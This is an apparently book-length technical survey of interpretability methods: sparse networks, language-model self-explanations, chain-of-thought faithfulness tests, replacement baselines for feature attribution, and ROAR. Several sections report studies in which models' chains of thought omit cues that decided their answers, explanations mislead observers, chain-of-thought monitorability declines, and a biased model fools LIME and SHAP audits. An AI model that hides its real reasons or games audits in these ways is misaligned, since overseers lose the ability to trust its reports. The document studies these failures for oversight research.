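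On new text, short rules reliably described 15 and 9.6 percent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but at least 85 percent of the non-zero weights in each sparse model had no reliable short description. A successful rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and readability, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still a challenge.

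The researchers have therefore tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one with layers that translate between their representations. Changing the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

Limiting a smaller part of the computation reduces performance less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows only a few neurons to be active at once in some of the layers, and its experiments suggest that making the layers moderately wider can make up for the lost performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) removes most of the attention connections from an already trained model without making it worse at predicting text. With fewer connections, it is easier to see which tokens exchange information, but the other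 layers, which process that information, are as hard to interpret as before.

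## Models that state their reasons in words

A language model can state the reasons for its own answer in a text that researchers call a *self-explanation*. Writing one takes a few more words of output, whereas sparse or modular networks take a lot of resources to build.

The best argument for self-explanations is that language can express things a list of importance scores can't. For the review "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", neither leave-one-out scores nor Shapley values show that "mediocre" or "bad" alone would have been enough for a negative prediction, but a model can write this in a sentence. It can also mention knowledge that isn't in the review, and users can ask it follow-up questions. However, a model's explanation can be convincing even if it's false.

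### Whether the answer depends on the explanation

*Predict-then-explain* systems produce an answer before explaining it, so the answer can't depend on the explanation. An example is when someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer.

An explanation written after the answer may still be accurate. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *causal* faithfulness, where the answer depends on the stated reasoning, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the text reflects how the model decided. A later explanation can have only the explanatory kind, because it cannot have affected the answer.

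*Explain-then-predict* systems resemble rationale models, except that the first network, the explainer, writes an explanation instead of selecting words. The predictor receives only this text, so its answer has to depend on it. Camburu and colleagues tried this in 2018 with *e-SNLI*, a data set of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). One pair is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" and "An adult dressed in black holds a stick". The explainer might write that holding a stick means using one's hands, and the predictor would answer "contradiction".

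The wording of an explanation can reveal the label regardless of its content. In e-SNLI, "X is a type of Y" often accompanies entailment, and "X is not the same as Y" often accompanies contradiction. A list of such templates covers 97.4 percent of the explanations in the training data. A predictor could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever it sees "is a type of", even when the explanation is false, as in "a stick is a type of hand". The explainer would then have chosen the label, and its sentence would only encode that choice, just as the length of a rationale can give away the answer.

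*NILE*, which Kumar and Talukdar introduced in 2020, removes this clue by using a separate explainer for each label. For every pair of sentences, the system writes one explanation for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral, and the predictor compares them. Since every input comes with all three kinds of explanation, their wording can't reveal the label. NILE was about as accurate as the best systems of its time and performed better on data from other sources. However, the three explanations don't show why the predictor chose one over the others.

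In another version of NILE, the predictor also receives the original sentences, so it can make a prediction without using the explanations. This is *joint* prediction and explanation, in which the model either receives both the input and the explanation or writes the explanation and the answer as one text. The answer may depend on the explanation, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

One remedy is to make the model derive its answer from the steps it states. *ProofWriter*, a 2021 system, decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises and gives a proof. One version generates the whole proof at once, so the proof may not match how the model reached its answer. Another derives one conclusion at a time and builds the proof from these conclusions. This ties the answer to the proof, but it is slower and limits the length of the input.

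### Chain of thought

The main kind of self-explanation today is the *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make models write a chain of thought, and that writing one made them much more accurate on complex questions. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought without examples in the prompt.

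Siegel and colleagues classify chain of thought as explain-then-predict because the model writes its reasoning before its answer. But the model still has access to the question when it writes the answer, so it could answer from the question alone. If the steps instead form a program that an interpreter runs, the answer must follow from them. Some systems generate several chains and return the most common answer. If seven of ten chains reach the same answer in different ways, no single chain explains the result.

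In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions a known influence on its answer. They added irrelevant cues to the prompts, such as a user's suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". On 13 reasoning tasks, these cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the answer suggested by the cue, only one mentioned the cue.

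In the same year, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham and colleagues examined causal faithfulness by cutting chains of thought short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the final answer changed. The results varied greatly between tasks. Writing a chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three of the eight tasks. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the chain misstates the model's reasons, since the model may have gone through similar steps internally.

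In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the cue experiment on reasoning models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

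These experiments are good evidence that chains of thought can omit a decisive influence, because the researchers added the influence themselves. But the experiments work only on models that follow the cues. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that newer models follow them less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. This doesn't mean the explanations have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

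### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted ordinary words into an input until the model's prediction changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. For example, one pair of sentences described a man in a black suit and "a tall person in a suit". When the researchers added "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the prediction changed from neutral to contradiction. The model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

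The researchers tested small language models on three data sets. For between 31 and 59 percent of the test cases, they found an insertion that changed the model's answer but was not mentioned in its explanation. They tried many insertions per case and needed only one to succeed, so these percentages are not the share of explanations that are unfaithful. They also compared four ways of combining prediction and explanation, such as using one network or two, and found that none was consistently more faithful. They acknowledge that an inserted word may change the answer indirectly by making the model rely on a different part of the text, and that an explanation that mentioned only that part would fail the test.

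Atanasova and colleagues' other test turns the stated reasons into a new input. One model had labelled a pair of sentences neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", so the stated reason led to a different label. On a task in which models choose which of two sentences violates common sense, this test showed that between 23 and 40 percent of the explanations were unfaithful. The test works only when the explanations are regular enough for a program to extract the reasons.

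The word-insertion test has a loophole, because a model that repeats its whole input as the explanation will always mention the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often an explanation mentions insertions that made no difference. Let h be the share of decisive insertions that explanations mention, m the share of other insertions that they mention, and k the number of decisive insertions divided by the number of others. The correlation between mattering and being mentioned is

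r = √k × (h − m) / √[(hk + m) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − m)]

Repeating the input makes both h and m equal to 1, so it no longer earns a good score. But the correlation depends on how many insertions are decisive, which has nothing to do with the explanations. Suppose a model can write short or long explanations with these rates:

| Explanations | h | m | r if 2% of insertions are decisive | r if 50% are decisive |
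|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The short explanations look much better than the long ones when decisive words are rare, and slightly worse when they are common. Decisive words are rare in practice. In the common-sense task, only 1.4 percent of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open language model. Siegel and colleagues address this by requesting explanations of several lengths, plotting h against m, and measuring the area under the curve. The score is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match it perfectly.

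They applied these measures to 75 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models within a family gave more faithful explanations, and faithfulness rose with accuracy. But even Qwen 2.5 72B made striking omissions. Given a text about a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, it gave a probability close to 100 percent that the text left open whether he was outdoors. When the building was described as "greyish", it gave a probability of 93.8 percent that he was outdoors, and its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

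"Greyish" makes a good test word because no person would expect it to matter. But the tasks are everyday ones in which a model has little reason to hide anything, so the results may not carry over to cases where an honest explanation would meet with disapproval. The inserted words were also all adjectives or adverbs, and Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a test could learn to mention only those.

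### Comparing the explanation with the model's internals

Tests on inputs and outputs can't show whether the model went through the steps it describes. Tutek and colleagues (2025) test this by *unlearning*. They alter the model's weights to remove the knowledge expressed in a reasoning step, then check how much its prediction changes. The larger the change, the more faithful they consider the explanation. Unlearning is meant to stop the model from using that knowledge, which it could still do if the step were only deleted from the text. But unlearning, like erasing a concept from a representation, may damage other information the model needs.

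*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) looks for the explanation's concepts in the model's representations, without changing the model's weights. One example is a question about the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. To answer "Sweden", the model should first identify Ingmar Bergman. The researchers use a second language model to extract the director's name from the explanation. They then translate the first model's representations into words and check whether the same name appears. If it does, they count the explanation as faithful.

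When Gemma-2 models answered such questions correctly, the proportion of faithful explanations rose from 48 percent for the smallest model to 69 percent for the largest. The correct intermediate name appeared in the models' representations in only 48 to 65 percent of these cases. In the rest, the models may have learned to link the film directly to the country, or the translation may have missed the name. Even when the name appears, it may not have influenced the answer, which is a long-standing problem with probes.

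For classification, Bhan and colleagues instead intervened on the model's representations. They weakened each concept that the explanation mentioned and measured how the predicted label's probability changed. On news articles that the models classified correctly, between 55 and 96 percent of the mentioned concepts passed this test. The middle-sized Gemma model did best, so results did not improve steadily with model size.

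In both versions, the score is the share of mentioned concepts that the test confirms, so it doesn't penalize omissions. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant mainly because of her age and slightly because of a gap in her employment. An explanation that mentions only the gap would get a perfect score. The word-insertion test would be better at catching such omissions, although it can't confirm the steps in between.

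### Helping observers predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, has the most favourable results so far. The researchers gave 18 language models descriptions of people or situations and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and an explanation. An observer then predicted the same model's answer for a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases came from real data and differed from the originals in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This avoids the odd sentences that random insertions can produce.

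The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the explanations have removed 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 percent of the error. The models' results ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. All the observers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would learn from the same explanations.

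An explanation can be helpful without drawing on any insight into the model. An outsider who knows medicine could write a sensible reason for a diagnosis, and an observer might find it useful. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of models | Error removed by own explanations | Error removed by other models' explanations |
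|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations helped observers more than other models' explanations did, which the researchers attribute to the models' privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of this knowledge may come from reading their own chains of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought before answering, had an advantage too. Other models' explanations still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the observers was available to an outsider who saw only the question and the answer.

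The averages also include some bad failures. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations removed only 6.0 percent of the observers' error on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 percent on predicting diabetes.

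### Objections to the existing tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. They also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so when an edit changes the answer, the edit's meaning may not be the cause. And they can answer from general knowledge even when the relevant words are missing. For example, a model may still call a review positive after someone removes every word of praise.

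These objections apply most strongly to tests that edit a text and run the model once. The February study addresses some of them by using natural cases and measuring how much random variation limits the observers. For Qwen3-32B, explanations removed 35.6 percent of the error, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed 77.8 percent. So the model's inconsistency accounts for some, but not most, of the remaining error. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that a result like the one with the missing words of praise can count against the explanation. If a model attributes its answer to the word "great" but gives the same answer when the text contains no praise, its explanation is at least incomplete.

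They also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful in principle, because a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text and has no access to a record of how it reached its answer. The comparison with other models' explanations is some evidence against this, though the advantage it found was small. They are also concerned that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

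Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make better decisions. For example, a doctor could treat a model's text as a set of arguments for and against a diagnosis and check them against the evidence. This use is sensible and doesn't require the text to describe the model. But actionability can't replace faithfulness for someone auditing the model, and Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

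A more direct response is to ask for explanations that users can check. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3-8B a review that ended "Alas, these are only hints." The model classified the review as negative and identified that sentence as the most important phrase. When asked for a small edit that would change its assessment, it replaced the sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Anyone can submit the edited review to the model and see whether the label changes. The phrases that the tested models picked out often agreed with human judgement but didn't fully match the models' decision process. The edited texts could be highly faithful, but each one needed checking.

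### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Training a model to give faithful explanations is hard because the correct explanations depend on what that particular model does, so nobody can write them in advance. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, generated approximate explanations by leave-one-out and trained the model to name the word with the highest score. They judged an explanation faithful if hiding the named word changed the answer.

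The share of faithful explanations for classifying short texts as positive or negative rose from 12 to 30 percent for a model with 7 billion weights and from 14 to 26 percent for one with 13 billion. These figures are low partly because the test is strict. Even a perfect explanation would fail when the evidence is redundant, as in "mediocre, maybe even bad". The explanations used for training passed only 30 to 34 percent of the time. Training a model to name the important word also made it better at rewriting a text to change the answer, which suggests it learned more than one format. In a few settings, though, scores fell.

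*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turned the word-insertion test into a reward. The researchers inserted a word or a hint into a question, then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. Its explanation should then mention the secrecy. The insertion changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always mentioned it would get no more reward than one that never did.

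With random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over to other data sets. The researchers also trained versions of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These versions became fairly good at this but still left the insertion out of their explanations, so a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to report it.

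Transfer to other kinds of influence was weak. After training on random words, Llama's correlation on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" was only 0.18, and training on hints didn't help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because auditors most want to discover influences that nobody thought to include in the training. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were decisive before training began and didn't update the labels as the model changed, so some of the gain may have come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old labels.

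## What to put in place of a removed part

To test whether "great" affected the label of "This movie is great. I love it.", we compare the classifier's output on this review with its output on a version without "great". The classifier still needs an input, so we must choose how to represent the missing word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as ways of simulating feature removal. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they turn the results into scores.

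The first of these choices can change a score a great deal. Suppose that reviews always have either "great" or "awful" in this position, and that the classifier gives "This movie is awful. I love it." a 0.37 probability of being positive. With invented but reasonable numbers for the other cases, "great" could receive any of these scores:

| What replaces "great" | Probability of "positive" | Score of "great" |
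|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| A placeholder that marks a hidden word | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| "awful" | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| The word from a random review | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| The word from a random review that also contains "I love it" | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In the fourth row, half of the reviews contain "great" and half contain "awful", so the result is the average of 0.97 and 0.37. In the last row, 95 percent contain "great", because people who write "I love it" seldom call a film awful. The score is tiny because the rest of the review already implied the missing word. All five calculations are correct, but the third measures how much it matters that the reviewer praised the film rather than condemning it, while the last measures how much "great" adds to what the other words suggest.

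### Inputs unlike the training data

Deletion leaves "This movie is . I love it.", which is *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. The usual objection is that the strange sentence may cause part of the drop in confidence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this isn't quite the right objection, because for a given trained model there is no doubt that replacing the word caused the drop. They worry instead that readers expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from data, and these scores may not. Suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative, and we explain its answer for "great" by replacing the word with a placeholder. The score then depends on the model's answer to the placeholder, which it never saw while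 learning the task. That answer comes largely from accidents such as the random numbers training started with, so "great" could get different scores from two equally good classifiers.

They also compared five ways of removing words from film reviews and sentence pairs, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words with each method and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less strange to the model. Using the placeholder or blocking attention to the removed words worked best. On film reviews, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder did, and deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

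Having another language model fill the gaps with likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, which is surprising because this replacement looks the most natural. I doubt this shows that the filled-in texts were unusual inputs for the models. A likely word can add new evidence, such as praise in a negative review, and a model that responds to it may be classifying the new text correctly.

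Off-distribution inputs can also let a biased model pass an audit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that both methods can make a model that discriminates by race or gender look unbiased, because they query it on unnatural inputs, where it may behave differently than it does on real cases.

### Independent or realistic replacements

Shapley values also need a rule for filling in the features left out of each subset. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) separates rules that use one fixed value, such as zero or the median, from those that average over many. Most of the dispute concerns two kinds of average. If S is the set of features we keep, with values x_S, the choices are:

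- *independent replacement*: draw the other features from the data without regard to x_S
- *realistic replacement*: draw them only from cases in which the kept features have the values x_S

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent replacement with a two-feature example that we can apply to film reviews. A model outputs 1 if a review contains "great" and 0 otherwise, and ignores "love". In the data, half of the reviews contain both words and half contain neither. For a review with both, the average outputs are:

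| Words kept | Independent | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| "great" | 1 | 1 |
| "love" | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With realistic replacement, keeping "love" implies that "great" is present too, so the output rises from ½ to 1. Averaging over the two orders in which we can add the words gives each word a Shapley value of ¼, even though the model ignores "love". Independent replacement gives "great" ½ and "love" 0.

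Janzing and colleagues point out that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever their relationship in the outside world. If we set one input, the others don't change to match it, so an explanation of the model shouldn't assume that they do. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with realistic replacement but used independent replacement as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with independent replacement.

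The argument against independent replacement is that it creates impossible cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which a person who has never married can be assigned the relationship "husband". The model could not have learned what to predict for such a person. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that restricts independent replacement to realistic inputs.

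Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the one with the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent version's ranking. But this result was inevitable, because in a linear model with weights βᵢ, the independent Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average, which is exactly how much the output falls when xᵢ becomes μᵢ.

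The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Realistic replacement found more of the 40 than independent replacement did. The model had kept only some genes from each group that varied together, and realistic replacement also gave credit to the others. That helps a biologist who wants to know which genes to test next, but it describes the data more than the model. For explaining the model faithfully, the argument for independent replacement is stronger, even though it creates impossible cases.

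Realistic replacement can still be useful for auditing a model. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without giving it body mass index, realistic replacement assigned importance to body mass index anyway, because it correlates with features such as waist size. A lender's model could depend on race in the same indirect way. If race isn't an input, independent replacement would correctly give it a score of 0, but that score wouldn't reveal the indirect dependence.

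A different choice may be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) includes a variant that draws each missing feature separately, so the replacements may not fit one another. This produces still more impossible cases, but analysts rated it the clearest variant in the study, which is evidence only of its plausibility.

### Baselines and values inside the network

With the usual black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of 0, as gradient × input does, even when the pixel is part of a black cat that the model is detecting. Suppose a cat detector's output is 1 − x, where x is a pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A black pixel on a black cat then scores 0 with a black baseline, 0.5 with a medium grey one and 1 with a white one.

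*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines, including the average input, samples from the training data, a blurred image and a paraphrase of a sentence. For text, Hase and colleagues used a sequence of placeholders instead of the zero vectors that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested. Even a sensible text baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, because points on the straight line between two word vectors usually don't correspond to any word.

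Researchers who intervene inside a network must also choose a replacement value. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5.5 for our review, averages 5 over all reviews, and adds its value directly to the output. Setting it to zero lowers the output by 5.5, but setting it to its average lowers the output by only 0.5. The drop of 5.5 includes a constant amount that the neuron adds for nearly every review, and later layers may rely on that amount. The drop of 0.5 reflects only what is particular to this review, which is usually what we want to explain.

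An average can be unnatural too. If a neuron is always either 0 or 10, it never takes its average value of 5. Copying the neuron's value from another review avoids this, but the copied value may conflict with the rest of the representation, and the result depends on which review it came from. For a different neuron, copying a value of 4 from one review lowers the output by 1.5, while copying a 6 from another raises it by 0.5. Averaging the change in output over many copied values gives a more stable result.

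### Retraining after removal

A different solution is to make the altered inputs familiar to a model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain) to test importance scores for image classifiers:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
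3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the method found useful pixels.

The case for retraining comes from an experiment that removed pixels at random. A network trained on ImageNet was 76.68 percent accurate. Replacing 90 percent of the pixels at random cut its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. The altered images therefore still held much of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it. When tested with retraining, ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random at finding important pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by squaring and averaging them or by computing their variance, did much better.

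The retrained network is no longer the one we wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose our film classifier relies entirely on "great", but "love" appears in all the same reviews. A new classifier trained without "great" would learn to use "love" instead and do just as well, so an explanation that correctly named "great" would score poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different shares of the input, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

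ROAR also rewards properties of an importance map that have nothing to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred existing importance maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81.

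They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. A retrained network was 71 percent accurate on bird photographs after the researchers removed half of each image as scattered random pixels, but 28 percent accurate after they removed one random rectangle of the same size. The network played no part in choosing which pixels to remove in either case. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels from which a new network can recover much of the content, and a blurred map produces fewer such gaps. A better ROAR score is therefore weak evidence that one map is more faithful than another.

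### Training a model to accept gaps

Developers can train a model from the start to handle missing words instead of retraining it after each removal. Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each example with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets, but the models handled missing words much better. On one set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words a random search had found most important lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points and the specially trained model's by 32. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs had exaggerated the importance of those words in the ordinary model.

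Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed the idea further with RoBERTa in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They left half the examples in each training batch intact and masked between 0 and 100 percent of the words in each of the others. Accuracy on complete texts didn't fall on any of the 16 data sets. They also used a statistical test to compare the model's representations of masked texts with those it normally produces, and found no sign that the masked texts were off-distribution, with a few exceptions when every word was masked.

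Explanations could then be tested on the same model they explained. The test masked the words that a method ranked highest, recomputed the ranking and repeated this until no words were left. The method's score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, so a negative score means the method did worse than random. "Signed" importance scores distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

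| Method | Film reviews | Synthetic reading task |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out did well on film reviews, probably because the model could now handle masked inputs, but integrated gradients did just as well on the reading task. The search came first on both, but it directly looks for the order that scores best on this test. Signed methods also have an advantage over unsigned ones, because masking only the supporting words can push the model towards the opposite label.

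Training took moderately longer, up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed on synthetic tasks, three out of five in the worst case. Madsen and colleagues tested only models that learn by filling in masked words, not models that generate text from left to right. They suggest that developers could instead tell a chatbot that parts of a text are redacted, but they didn't test whether this makes the gaps familiar enough. In their argument for new approaches to interpretability, they cite work that trained GPT-2, which writes from left to right, to accept partial inputs. They add that searching for the best explanation is still difficult, because each word is either masked or not and the search can't move gradually between the two.

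This training also changes the model. If a company deploys the new version, the tests apply to the model that people use, which is an advantage over ROAR. But if the company keeps its old model, a good explanation of the new model may not be faithful to the old one.

### Choosing a replacement for a purpose

Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of scoring features makes assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting those assumptions. If a report includes the baseline or the source of the replacement values, readers can at least see what comparison the scores are based on. The best replacement depends on which comparison they need.

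A rejected loan applicant needs a comparison with something that could have been different, such as a smaller loan, and the bank can test it on its actual model. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses race directly should change race while keeping the other features fixed, but should also test realistic pairs of applicants in case the model behaves differently on unnatural inputs. To find out whether other features act as proxies for race, the auditor needs to know how those features are related to race in the data. For a text classifier, replacing a word with a fluent alternative such as "awful" shows the effect of a change in meaning. A placeholder is better for measuring the effect of missing information if the model has learned to handle placeholders.

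When the purpose doesn't settle which replacement to use, it helps to try several reasonable ones. If "great" is the most important word with all of them, the choice makes little difference to that conclusion. If its rank changes, someone has to find out why before using any of the scores. One way is to retrain the classifier from different random starting weights. If the scores vary widely between equally accurate copies, that would suggest that they reflect accidents of training. If they are stable across copies but still differ between replacements, that would suggest that the replacements make different comparisons.

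## Whether the five families are really distinct

Integrated gradients and deletion tests both compare the input with a version that lacks something, which is why integrated gradients need a baseline and deletion tests need a replacement word. Yet Lyu and colleagues put the two methods in different families. Because of overlaps like this, some researchers think that many explanation methods differ less than their names suggest.

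### Three techniques, each used three times

Zhang and colleagues sort methods by what receives credit for a prediction: input features, training examples or parts of the model. They argue that three research communities, working mostly apart, have developed the same techniques for all three. One technique is to change something and observe the effect (perturbation), another is to compute gradients, and another is to fit a linear model to the results of many changes. This is the core of their comparison:

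| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, one change at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Perturbation, Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient × input, SmoothGrad | Similarity of gradients | Attribution patching |
| Second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | – |
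| Gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

Occlusion applies leave-one-out to images, covering parts of the image with grey squares instead of deleting words. TracIn compares the gradients of a training example and a test case at each step of training and adds up the results. COAR gives every component a score and estimates the effect of disabling a group by adding the scores of its members.

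Some of these methods are very close mathematically. Influence functions estimate the effect of an intervention, while the dot product of two gradients measures similarity, but their formulas differ only in sign and in the inverse Hessian that influence functions include. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, the two methods give the same ranking of training examples.

Zhang and colleagues suggest research to fill the empty cell, since second derivatives might also help find important components. They acknowledge that some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, use none of the three techniques. Their comparison covers only methods that assign scores, so it excludes rule lists and written explanations.

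### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make a more precise claim about scores for input features. They show that eight methods all approximate the model f with a linear model g by minimizing

average of ℓ(f, g) over altered versions of the input

The methods differ only in which altered inputs they use (the *neighbourhood*) and in the loss ℓ, which is the squared difference between either the two models' outputs or their gradients.

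| Method | Neighbourhood | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Input plus noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
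| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features removed, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

In an experiment with a neural network that predicts life expectancy, the methods' scores fell into two clusters, depending on whether a method measures responsiveness or contribution. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar scores. Gradient × input and integrated gradients belong to the same family as plain gradients, but their scores were closer to those of LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion.

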